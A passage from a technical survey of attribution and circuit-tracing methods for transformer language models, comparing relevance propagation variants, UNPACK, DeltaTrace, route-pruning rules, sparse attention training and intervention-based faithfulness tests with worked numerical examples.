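where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs supply 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. A neuron's non-linear function passes its relevance back unchanged, which amounts to the straight-line approximation in DecompX.

Versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat attention. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also traces relevance to the queries and keys that produced the weights.

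AttnLRP has two special rules. Where two numbers are multiplied, each gets half the relevance of their product. An attention weight $a_j$ and a value entry $v_{jp}$ that help to produce the output entry $o_p$ therefore each get

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{a_jv_{jp}}{o_p}\,R(o_p)$$

from it, and the weight adds up what it gets from all output entries. The rule for the softmax then passes relevance from the weights to the attention scores:

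$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_m R(a_m)\Big)$$

Finally, the product rule divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

Suppose two sources have scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.881 and 0.119. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.238 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.762 is not assigned to either score. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to the relevance that a bias absorbs, since softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero.

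The softmax rule accounts for competition between sources. Raising both scores by 1 would leave the weights unchanged and change the relevances to 0.358 and −0.119, which still add up to 0.238. A component that raises every score by the same amount therefore gets no net relevance.

The equal split of products is harder to justify. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any of the three numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. The paper reports the same problem in a small image classifier without softmax. Two orders of multiplication gave identical outputs, but AttnLRP's scores under the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

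In BERT, CP-LRP scores correlated better than AttnLRP scores with the effect of masking single tokens on short film-review sentences (0.52 versus 0.22). On longer reviews, the correlations were almost the same (0.26 and 0.25). Freezing the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers. But when tokens were removed cumulatively, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on the short sentences, so neither version was clearly superior.

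Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP for transformers also ignore position encodings, so some relevance is lost.

### ALTI-Logit against relevance propagation

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on about 29,000 natural sentences. In each case, a model chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the methods had to explain the difference between the two logits. The researchers treated the verb's subject, which a grammar parser identified, as the correct explanation.

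The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject. A method scores 1 if the subject ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on. "LRP" is the version with frozen attention weights.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
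| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, each by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed with the model. In the Llama examples they display, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the start-of-text token, which is usually an attention sink. This may partly explain its lower score on Llama, but they didn't test this. ALTI-Logit would have needed a substantial redesign to run on BERT, because BERT normalizes after each block.

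The signs of the scores were less useful than the ranking. On GPT-2 small, treating tokens with positive scores as part of the subject and all others as outside it classified only 33% of tokens correctly with ALTI-Logit and 41% with AttnLRP, compared with 50% for random signs. A positive score evidently doesn't mark a token as the grammatical evidence, and other words may well have helped the model choose the verb.

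The comparison also corrected an error in the verb-agreement test from Ferrando and colleagues' 2023 study, which had treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer even when the verb belonged to another. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger difference than that between some of the methods.

Most real failures are more complicated than a choice between two verb forms. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain why Qwen3 models preferred a wrong token to a right one on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and acting as an agent. To qualify, a failure had to be correctable by replacing a single token and have a logit difference of more than 1. Only 41% of the failures in mathematics and 17–21% of the others met these conditions. The scores were informative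 for some of the failures that remained, but not all.

### UNPACK

UNPACK, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, builds on their idea of freezing both the attention weights and the neuron activations. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the logit, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. It then passes this credit back in two stages, which it repeats until all the credit has reached the input embeddings.

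Stage 1 divides a component's credit $I$ among the vectors that the component added together. For a head, these are the contribution vectors from its source positions. For a feed-forward block, they are the vectors that its neurons wrote. The vector $c_i$ gets

$$I_i = I\,\frac{r_i}{D}, \qquad r_i = c_i\cdot d$$

At the last position, $d$ is the output direction of the predicted word. Further back, $d$ is the vector that the attention or feed-forward block wrote, so the division resembles the signed projection.

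The natural choice for the denominator $D$ would be the sum of all the $r_i$. Like the projection, however, it would give huge scores whenever the terms nearly cancelled, so UNPACK sets a floor:

$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k r_k\Big|,\ \beta\sum_k |r_k|\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

In the example, head 1 contributes −3 from A and 1 from B to the logit of "France", for a total of −2. The floor is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so $D$ is −3.2 instead of −2. A gets −1.875 and B gets 0.625, which add up to −1.25. The remaining −0.75 is assigned to neither token, so the final scores are not complete. With this β, the floor takes effect whenever the opposing terms make up more than a tenth of the total absolute value.

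Stage 2 passes the credit to the earlier components that made this contribution possible. For a neuron, they are the components that wrote its input. For a head, the credit splits into three equal parts:

- The key branch follows the components at the source position that contributed to the key, in proportion to what they added to the attention score.
- The query branch does the same for the query, at the destination position.
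- The value branch follows the components at the source position that wrote the copied content.

If source A has a credit of 3, the value, key and query branches each get 1. In the Mary and John task, the second "John" can therefore get credit for affecting where attention goes, which a method with only a value branch would miss. But the key and query branches divide each attention score separately, so a component that raised the scores of all sources equally would get credit in UNPACK even though it changed no attention weight. It would get no overall credit in AttnLRP.

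The model's arithmetic doesn't require each branch to get a third. Chen and colleagues also describe the floor, and the use of the block's own output as a direction, as choices. Their trials suggest that the floor is necessary but that its exact height matters little. On 15 short prompts, rankings were no better than chance without the floor, but they passed a deletion test on every prompt for β from 0.2 to 2.

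The choice of direction had more effect. Dividing credit by attention weight alone made the first token, an attention sink, score highest in 32% of the Mary and John prompts and 18% of prompts about facts, while under UNPACK's rule it never scored highest.

Besides being checked against ablations and known circuits, the token scores were tested on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. The input embeddings were set to zero one at a time, starting from either the highest- or the lowest-scoring token, and the area between the two probability curves was measured. A larger area means a better ranking. UNPACK scored 0.085, *Information Flow Routes* 0.084, AttnLRP 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049.

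So a method whose scores ignore the output word did practically as well as UNPACK. The test covers only one word per sentence, the one the model predicted, and a token that is important for the final vector is usually important for that word too.

Word-specific scores have an advantage when studying a word the model rejected. In the Mary and John task, the second "John" can support predicting "John" by being copied, but it also triggers the heads that suppress the name. Chen and colleagues measured this token's credit for predicting "John" as a percentage of all positive credit. They compared it with the credit an unrepeated name in the same position got for predicting itself and for predicting another name.

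| Method | Repeated name, for itself | Unrepeated name, for itself | Unrepeated name, for another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information Flow Routes* | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| CP-LRP | 26.2 | 73.9 | 2.5 |
| AttnLRP | 2.1 | 54.5 | −4.3 |
| UNPACK | 7.3 | 23.9 | 8.7 |

All three signed methods show that a name normally supports its own prediction and that repetition removes most of this support. CP-LRP preserves the most credit, perhaps because it freezes the attention weights and part of the suppression works through them. UNPACK shows the strongest suppression relative to its own scale, but nobody knows the correct percentages, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that its numbers are better.

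### DeltaTrace

LRP and UNPACK divide the size of an output. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, divides the change in the log-probability of a fixed response $y$ when the context is masked:

$$\Delta F = \log p(y\mid\text{original context}) - \log p(y\mid\text{masked context})$$

The response can be a long chain of reasoning as well as an answer, and its log-probability is then the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. DeltaTrace masks the context by replacing every token it has to explain with the end-of-text marker. The resulting token scores add up to $\Delta F$.

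The method runs the model on both versions and then makes one backward pass. For a non-linear function, it uses the slope between the two observed points instead of the gradient at one of them. In the earlier example, where the network caps its output at 1, this slope is 1, although the gradient at the end point is zero.

For attention, both the weight $a$ and the value $v$ can change between the runs. With bars for averages over the two runs, the change in their product is exactly

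$$\Delta(av) = \bar a\,\Delta v + \bar v\,\Delta a$$

If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 5, the product rises by 2.8. The change in the value contributes 1.6 (the average weight, 0.4, times 4), and the change in the weight contributes 1.2 (the average value, 3, times 0.4). Each contribution is an average over the two orders in which the changes could happen, so for a single product it equals the Shapley value.

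In products of more than two factors, the credit each factor gets still depends on how the model groups them. If the factors of 2 × 3 × 4 all start from zero, DeltaTrace's rule, like AttnLRP's, assigns them 6, 6 and 12 when the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The total is a measured effect, but its division among tokens is still partly a convention.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, which traces contributions through generated reasoning, and five other methods on 1,243 examples. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of 13 tasks on RISE, the token-removal test in which lower is better. These are some of the results, along with the share of relevant tokens that each method found within a fixed budget:

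| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Relevant tokens found, FlashTrace | Relevant tokens found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Finding the values of eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Following a ten-step chain of variables | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83.4% | 90.5% |

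On all three tasks that asked for the values of several keys, FlashTrace had better RISE scores, but DeltaTrace found more of the relevant tokens. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact in 85% of the 48 examples, compared with 75% for FlashTrace and 88% for AttnLRP. The gap between DeltaTrace and AttnLRP is a single example.

Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a recurrent memory, gave similar results. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 9 of 13 tasks, and found every supporting fact in 96% of the HotpotQA examples, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2.

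DeltaTrace's advantage on RISE may come partly from the test's design. RISE masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker as DeltaTrace and rescores the same fixed response, so it measures nearly the same quantity that DeltaTrace attributes. FlashTrace doesn't use a masked run. Being specific to the output was not enough by itself to improve RISE scores, since AttnLRP scored worse than *Information Flow Routes* on all 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B.

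## Selecting the most important connections

A 100-token prompt creates about five million connections in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. That is too many to read, so researchers keep only the highest-scoring ones. Different rules for choosing them can produce very different graphs from the same scores.

### Tracing routes back from the prediction

Ferrando and Voita build the graph from the top down. Their algorithm starts with a single node, the last token's final vector, from which the model makes its prediction. It then repeats three steps:

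1. Score every vector in the sum that forms the node by its proximity score (how much the sum's L1 norm falls without it), as a share of the node's total.
2. Keep the connections that score above a threshold τ.
3. Move to the nodes that these connections come from and treat each of them in the same way.

The feed-forward block and the residual path both lead from the top node down to the node after the attention block, where vectors from other tokens come in. If one of these vectors scores above τ, the search continues at that token's position, one layer down. The search ends when no kept connection leads to a new node. All the vectors come from one ordinary forward pass.

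Attention needs an extra step because a source token can send vectors through several heads. Ferrando and Voita first drop each head's connections that score below τ, then rescale the remaining scores to add up to one, and only then sum the heads for each source token. Suppose the residual path scores 0.60, token B scores 0.20 through one head and 0.08 through another, and token A scores 0.03 through each of four heads. With τ = 0.04, all four connections from A are dropped. The other scores add up to 0.88, so rescaling raises the residual path to 0.68 and B to 0.32. If the heads were summed first, A would score 0.12 and be kept.

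The threshold is also local, since each vector is scored only against the others that enter the same node. Suppose token C supplies 5% of the final vector, and token D supplies 5% of the vector at C. Multiplying the shares, as rollout does, would give D only 0.25% of the final vector through C. But both connections score 0.05, so τ = 0.04 keeps both. A route can therefore include many connections into tokens that contribute little to the final vector.

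Ferrando and Voita used τ = 0.04 to draw the routes for single predictions in GPT-2 small, τ = 0.03 to count how often each of its heads appeared in the routes, and τ = 0.01 for Llama 2 7B. They give no rule for choosing τ. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turns the algorithm into interactive software and lets the user set the threshold. The software draws the routes for every position in a text. At the same threshold, the routes in a small GPT-2 model were wide for some predictions and narrow for others. Clicking on an attention connection shows which head was mostly responsible for it.

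### What the routes show in Llama 2

Because the algorithm doesn't need a contrasting prompt, it also works on ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and recorded how much each head and feed-forward block contributed to each token's vector. They then plotted the tokens, placing those with similar patterns of contributions close together.

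Function words, such as articles and prepositions, formed groups by part of speech, while most content words were in one large group. A group of 826 punctuation marks lay far from the rest, and all but three of them were the first period in their text.

These periods received almost nothing from any head or feed-forward block except in the first and last few layers. Even with τ = 0.01, their routes ran almost straight up the residual path. Later tokens also attended to the period much as they did to the start-of-text token. In one head in layer 18, for example, tokens after the first period divided their attention between the period and the start-of-text token. The period thus seems to become a second attention sink and remain one until the last three layers.

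The same thing happens when the period doesn't end a sentence, as with the one after "St" in "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita suggest that this could sometimes make the model generate wrong text, but they didn't test it.

The scores also identify heads that matter in most texts. Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its contribution comes from the token just before the destination. Llama 2 had several, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers. Lower layers also contain important heads that gather the earlier pieces of a word split into several tokens.

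Other heads matter only for certain kinds of text. Some of the most important heads for addition problems were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text, and computer code and non-English text had different important heads as well. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but each also used a few of its own.

The weights of some specialized heads are consistent with this. Ferrando and Voita took the directions that a head's value and output matrices amplify most and looked up which words those directions promote. For heads important for code, the words included "iOS", "Xcode" and "Java".

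### Thresholds, fixed numbers and shares

A fixed threshold works well when a few connections supply most of a node's vector, but can fail when many connections supply a little each. The table shows how many connections each rule keeps for two example nodes, and what share of the node's score those connections hold. The concentrated node has eight incoming connections, with scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The even node has twenty-five, each with a score of 0.04.

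| Rule | Concentrated node | Even node |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above τ = 0.04 | 5 connections (90%) | None |
| Scores above τ = 0.03 | 6 connections (94%) | 25 connections (100%) |
| Top 5 at each node | 5 connections (90%) | 5 connections (20%) |
| 80% share at each node | 4 connections (85%) | 20 connections (80%) |
| 80% share of the layer | 6 connections (94%) | 25 connections (100%) |

Lowering τ from 0.04 to 0.03 adds one connection at the concentrated node and all twenty-five at the even node. At τ = 0.04, the search stops at the even node and doesn't trace where that node's information came from.

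Keeping a fixed number of connections at each node guarantees that the search can continue. Manvi and Tajreen start at the answer position and keep its 15 highest-scoring incoming connections from any layer and head. They then do the same for the tokens those connections come from, going back four steps in total. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts with a repeated pattern, keeping 5 connections gave unreliable results, while keeping 10 or more worked well. Adding a strict score threshold removed the connections that mattered.

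The search used a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of connections per token, but the total it kept varied, averaging 71 connections for the repeated patterns and 195 for Mary and John prompts. We would expect 195 if the search had reached 13 positions and kept 15 connections into each. Manvi and Tajreen warn that fixed limits will miss more as prompts get longer.

A fixed number also forces an arbitrary choice at the even node, because all twenty-five connections have equal scores. So does an 80% share, which keeps twenty of them and drops five that score just as high. But a share still adapts to how the scores are distributed, because it adds connections from the highest score down until their scores reach the chosen percentage of the total.

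Tan and colleagues, who trace why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one, offer two rules for pruning their graphs. Let $A_{ji}$ be the relevance that passes from token $j$ in one layer to token $i$ in an earlier layer. A global threshold keeps every connection with

$$|A_{ji}| > \tau$$

This suits graphs in which scores have a similar size in every layer. For other graphs, they set a separate threshold for each pair of layers. They sort the absolute values as $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_K$ and find the smallest $k^*$ for which

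$$\sum_{k=1}^{k^*} a_k \;\ge\; p\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

Then they keep every connection with an absolute value of at least $a_{k^*}$. With $p$ = 0.8, this preserves at least 80% of the relevance between the two layers.

If the two nodes in the example make up a whole layer, the scores total 2.00 and the selected connections must add up to at least 1.60. The five highest scores add up to 0.90, so reaching 1.60 takes 18 of the connections that score 0.04. The threshold is therefore 0.04. All 26 connections with that score meet it, so the rule keeps 31 of the 33 connections and 97% of the total score.

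The result changes if the scores also reflect how much each node matters to the output, as relevance scores do. Suppose the even node is a tenth as relevant, so its connections score 0.004 each. The total is then 1.10, 80% of which is 0.88. The five strongest connections at the concentrated node add up to 0.90, so the rule keeps those five and drops all of the even node's connections. Applying the 80% share to each node separately would still keep twenty of them.

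### Disconnected pieces and dead ends

Pruning each layer separately can leave connections that have no path to the final layer. For example, a connection from token X to token Y may pass the threshold in one layer even though every connection from Y to the next layer falls below it. Tan and colleagues therefore start from the last token's final vector and discard every node that has no remaining path to it.

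Ferrando and Voita don't need this step, because their search only moves down from the final vector. But both methods can leave dead ends lower in the graph. If all the connections into a node fall below the threshold, the node stays in the graph without its sources, so the graph shows that the node influenced the prediction but doesn't link it to any word of the prompt. Removing disconnected pieces doesn't solve this, since the node is still connected to the output.

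### Longer prompts and more heads

Scores that add up to one get smaller as the number of connections grows. With $n$ visible tokens and $H$ heads, the node after an attention block has $nH + 1$ incoming connections, including the residual path:

| Heads | Visible tokens | Connections into the node | Average score | τ = 0.04 as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 181 | 0.0055 | 7 |
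| 12 | 100 | 1,201 | 0.0008 | 48 |
| 32 | 15 | 481 | 0.0021 | 19 |
| 32 | 100 | 3,201 | 0.0003 | 128 |

At most 24 connections can score above 0.04, no matter how many there are, because 25 such scores would add up to more than one.

Longer prompts have this effect even if a head contributes as much as before. Suppose one head supplies a fifth of a node's total score, spread evenly over the tokens it reads. If it reads four tokens, each connection scores 0.05 and passes the threshold τ = 0.04, but if it reads ten, each scores only 0.02 and none passes.

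Having more heads lowers the scores in the same way. If a single token supplies 60% of the total, divided equally among heads, each connection scores 0.05 with 12 heads but only 0.019 with 32. A threshold of 0.04 would then remove the node's main source before the scores are summed across heads. This may be why Ferrando and Voita used a lower threshold for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 heads per layer, than for GPT-2 small, which has 12, though they don't give a reason.

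A cumulative share avoids the problem but produces larger graphs. If a node had 3,201 connections with equal scores, an 80% share would keep 2,561 of them.

Feed-forward blocks don't face this dilution, because each one competes only with the residual path. A block with a score of 0.30 easily passes any of the thresholds above. If that score were divided equally among 3,000 neurons, each would score 0.0001 and none would pass. Finding a whole feed-forward block in a route is therefore weaker evidence that it is important than finding a single head. Ferrando and Voita suggest using separate thresholds for attention and feed-forward connections, but didn't try it. In their software, Tufanov and colleagues keep each block whole when selecting routes and rank its neurons only when a user clicks on it.

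### Best-first search under a total budget

Another approach is to set the total number of connections in the graph. Kervadec and colleagues introduced one such method, s-Trace, in May 2026. It scores each connection by its L1 norm as a share of the total at its node. The search starts with a list of all connections into the last token's final vector. It moves the highest-scoring connection from the list to the graph, adds the connections into the newly reached node to the list, and repeats until the graph has $s$ connections.

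For example, suppose the final vector receives 0.60 from node P, 0.25 from node Q and 0.15 from node R. P receives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 from three input tokens, and Q receives 0.90 and 0.10 from two others. If the search is limited to five connections, it selects them in this order: 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.25, 0.90. The strongest connection comes last because the search doesn't consider Q's incoming connections until it reaches Q.

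Ferrando and Voita's rule would keep the same five connections with τ = 0.20, because the search takes every connection above 0.20 that it can reach before it takes any that score 0.20 or less. If both methods use the same scores, setting a budget therefore amounts to choosing a separate threshold for each prompt, except that the budget may run out while the search is still exploring its last branch. A fixed budget makes graphs from different prompts and models comparable in size, but it may be too small for some predictions and needlessly large for others.

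*Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* (2026) introduced Auto-Emergence, which uses a similar search but stops when it has reached every input token. Yu and Xia applied it to two models that generate music, summing the proximity scores for each source token over heads. The search begins with the last position in all layers, so it doesn't need to select the connections along that position's residual path. Each time it selects a connection, it also keeps the source token's residual path below that point.

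In the larger model, ChatMusician, the selected connections made up 1.7% of all connections between different tokens, and the resulting graph kept about 25% of the total contribution score. In the smaller model, MuPT, these figures were 5.3% and about 30%. These results overstate how concentrated the flow between tokens is, because the score totals also include what each position contributed to itself. The stopping rule can also make the graph larger than necessary, because the search may have to add many other connections before it reaches a single unimportant token.

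How concentrated the flow is may also indicate whether a model's answer is right. *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It proposes that an answer is more likely to be right if it draws on few tokens, and if the tokens that contribute most are also the most relevant to the question. Adjusting the model's confidence using both signs gave an average AUROC of 0.70 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next-best method scored 0.65.

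### How many connections a prediction needs

Kervadec and colleagues used s-Trace to measure how much of a model one prediction requires. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia with an average length of 40 words. For each passage, they extracted graphs of 26 sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of all connections. They then ran the model with every other connection set to zero and compared its probabilities $\hat P$ with the full model's probabilities $P$, using the total variation distance:

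$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |P(w) - \hat P(w)|$$

If the full model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reduced model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. An error of 0 means the two models give identical probabilities, and an error of 1 means no word has a nonzero probability in both models.

In all ten models, the error was high when fewer than 0.01% of connections were kept, fell steeply between 0.01% and 1%, and fell slowly after that. With about 0.1% of connections, the reduced models recovered the most likely next token. With 1%, they recovered the most likely tokens that together hold 40–60% of the probability. Going beyond 60% took about ten times as many connections.

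For the 100-token prompt with five million connections, 0.1% is about 5,000 connections and 1% is about 50,000, so even a graph that gets only the top token right is far too large to read as a diagram. Kervadec and colleagues recommend 0.1% as a minimum size for circuits meant to be at least roughly faithful to the model, though they accept that better methods might find smaller ones. Their search isn't guaranteed to find the best graph of a given size, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of connections needed for a prediction.

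The smallest graphs have high error because they have too few connections to contain any information from the prompt. A passage of 40 words is roughly 50 tokens long, which gives a model with 32 layers of 32 heads about 1.27 million connections. A budget of 0.001% allows 13 of them, but any route from the final vector to an input embedding has to pass through both blocks of every layer, which takes 64. Consistent with this, the smallest graphs consisted almost entirely of connections in the last layers. With a budget of 0.1%, early and early-middle layers supplied about 80% of the connections.

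The graphs at 0.1% were about 50% attention, 30% residual and 20% feed-forward connections, although attention connections make up more than 99% of the full graph. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that only a tiny fraction of attention connections is necessary. Part of this imbalance probably comes from the scoring, since feed-forward and residual connections compete with far fewer others at their nodes. But the scoring can't explain all of it, because a random search that always took the residual and feed-forward connections first had a higher error at every size.

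Many components recurred across graphs. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequent 20% of components (each a head, a feed-forward block or the residual path in a particular layer) accounted for 80% of the connections in the 0.1% graphs. The graphs of two randomly chosen passages shared about half of their combined components.

The number of connections needed also varied with the prediction. Kervadec and colleagues summarized each passage by the area under its curve of error against graph size, where a larger area means the model needed more connections. The area tended to be larger when the model was less certain about the next token, but the correlation was weak (0.22 on average across models). It tended to be smaller when the predicted token was common (correlations between −0.22 and −0.45). Passages that needed many connections in one model often needed many in another too (an average correlation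 of 0.52).

Selecting connections took much less time than checking them. For 100 passages in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, scoring took 2 hours and 10 minutes, and the search took 50 minutes for all 26 sizes. Running the reduced models to measure their errors took 32 hours.

### Training a model to use fewer connections

All these rules select from the connections that a model already has. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead retrain the model so that there are fewer to select from. They add a gate $g_{ij}$ to every connection in a head. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the query and key determine how likely it is to open:

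$$z_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \Pr(g_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector and $z_i$ is the head's output before the output matrix. Unlike a small softmax weight, a closed gate removes a connection entirely.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the limit and eases when the loss is over it, so training removes connections only while the model still predicts nearly as well as before.

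Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

In GPT-2, the training texts were 64 tokens long, which gives each head 2,080 visible pairs of tokens. Keeping 0.22% of them leaves between four and five connections per head for 64 destinations, so a head writes nothing to most destinations. A rule that keeps a fixed number of connections for each destination can't produce this pattern, since even one per destination would leave 64. Draye and colleagues also note that imposing such a rule on a finished model damages its performance. Because the gates act after the softmax, a head that has no useful information to write can close them all instead of sending its attention to a sink.

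To test whether the sparse model was easier to explain, they used cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that describe feed-forward outputs as combinations of a few features. For ten prompts, they built graphs of how features influence one another in GPT-2 and measured how much of each link passed through each pair of query and key tokens in each head. They then ranked the pairs and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total attribution. It took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in the sparse model than in the original, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating a graph's attributions took minutes instead of hours, because a closed connection has an attribution of exactly zero.

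For example, with the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". In the sparse version, five late heads were enough. All five read from the token "large" and wrote directly to the last position, and their keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

Draye and colleagues take such results to suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. But retraining may also change how a model solves a task. In a small experiment, they trained two four-layer models to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with a penalty on connections. Both gave correct sums. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions, while the sparse one first retrieved the two digits it had to add and then used the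 carry only when there was one. The connections that explain the sparse model well would therefore be a wrong explanation of the ordinary model.

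## Testing attribution scores against interventions

A graph of high-scoring connections is a hypothesis about what the model used to make a prediction. To test it, researchers change the input or the model's internal values and check whether the output changes as expected from the scores. Different tests can give different results for the same connection because some disturb much more of the computation than others.

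### What each test changes

The broadest test is to delete or mask a token in the input. A large change in the prediction shows that the model relied on the token, but not how. Removing a token also changes the queries, keys and values of every token that attended to it, so the model no longer computes the attention weights that the scores describe. This test can therefore check scores for whole input tokens but not for single connections between them.

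*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces a narrower test called value zeroing. It sets one source token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer and leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. The rest of the layer runs as usual. The cosine distance between a destination token's output vectors with and without the zeroing measures how much that token depended on the source.

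One can also cut a single connection in a single head by setting its attention weight to zero, with or without rescaling the remaining weights. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with its value from a contrasting prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) separately replaces the source token's value, the source token's key and the destination token's query, which distinguishes a change in what a head copies from a change in where it attends.

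The "Rome is in" example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the contrasting prompt is "Paris is in", and "Paris" has an attention score of 1 and a transformed vector of (0, 2), compared with 2 and (2, 0) for "Rome".

| Intervention on "Rome" | Head's output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.575, 0.335) | – |
| Set its value to zero | (0.245, 0.335) | (−1.330, 0) |
| Cut the connection and rescale the other weights | (0.731, 1.000) | (−0.844, 0.665) |
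| Replace its value with that of "Paris" | (0.245, 1.665) | (−1.330, 1.330) |
| Replace its key with that of "Paris" | (1.267, 0.578) | (−0.308, 0.243) |

Only value zeroing removes exactly the contribution vector, (1.33, 0). Replacing the key changes the output only by shifting attention, an effect that no score computed with frozen attention can predict.

The tests also give conflicting results in real models. In pretrained BERT, value-zeroing scores combined across layers had a correlation of only 0.26 with the effect of blanking out input words, though this was the best result in the comparison. The Euclidean norm reached 0.19, ALTI 0.17 and raw attention weights −0.10.

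### Edge attribution patching

Patching every connection separately would take millions of runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with a method known as edge attribution patching. Let $M$ be the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}} \approx (z_u^* - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

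Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the vectors that $u$ writes on the original and contrasting prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of $v$. If patching changes the vector from (1.33, 0) to (0, 1.33) and the gradient is (2, −1), the estimated effect is −1.33 × 2 + 1.33 × (−1) = −3.99.

The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. It recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods on average across the tasks Syed and colleagues tried. But the estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same while the vector changes. Later versions therefore use integrated gradients or conductance, which account for how the gradient changes between the two prompts.

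The original method gave each connection between components one score for the whole text. Haklay and colleagues extended it to connections between tokens. They recompute a head's output with one value, key or query replaced, then multiply the change by the gradient at that output. This method calculates the softmax exactly and approximates only the effect of the head's output on the prediction.

### The faithfulness ratio

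To test a whole circuit, researchers run the model with only the circuit's connections responding to the original prompt. All other connections keep the values they had on the contrasting prompt. Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the model's change in behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(x_1) - M(x_0)}{M(x_1) - M(x_0)}$$

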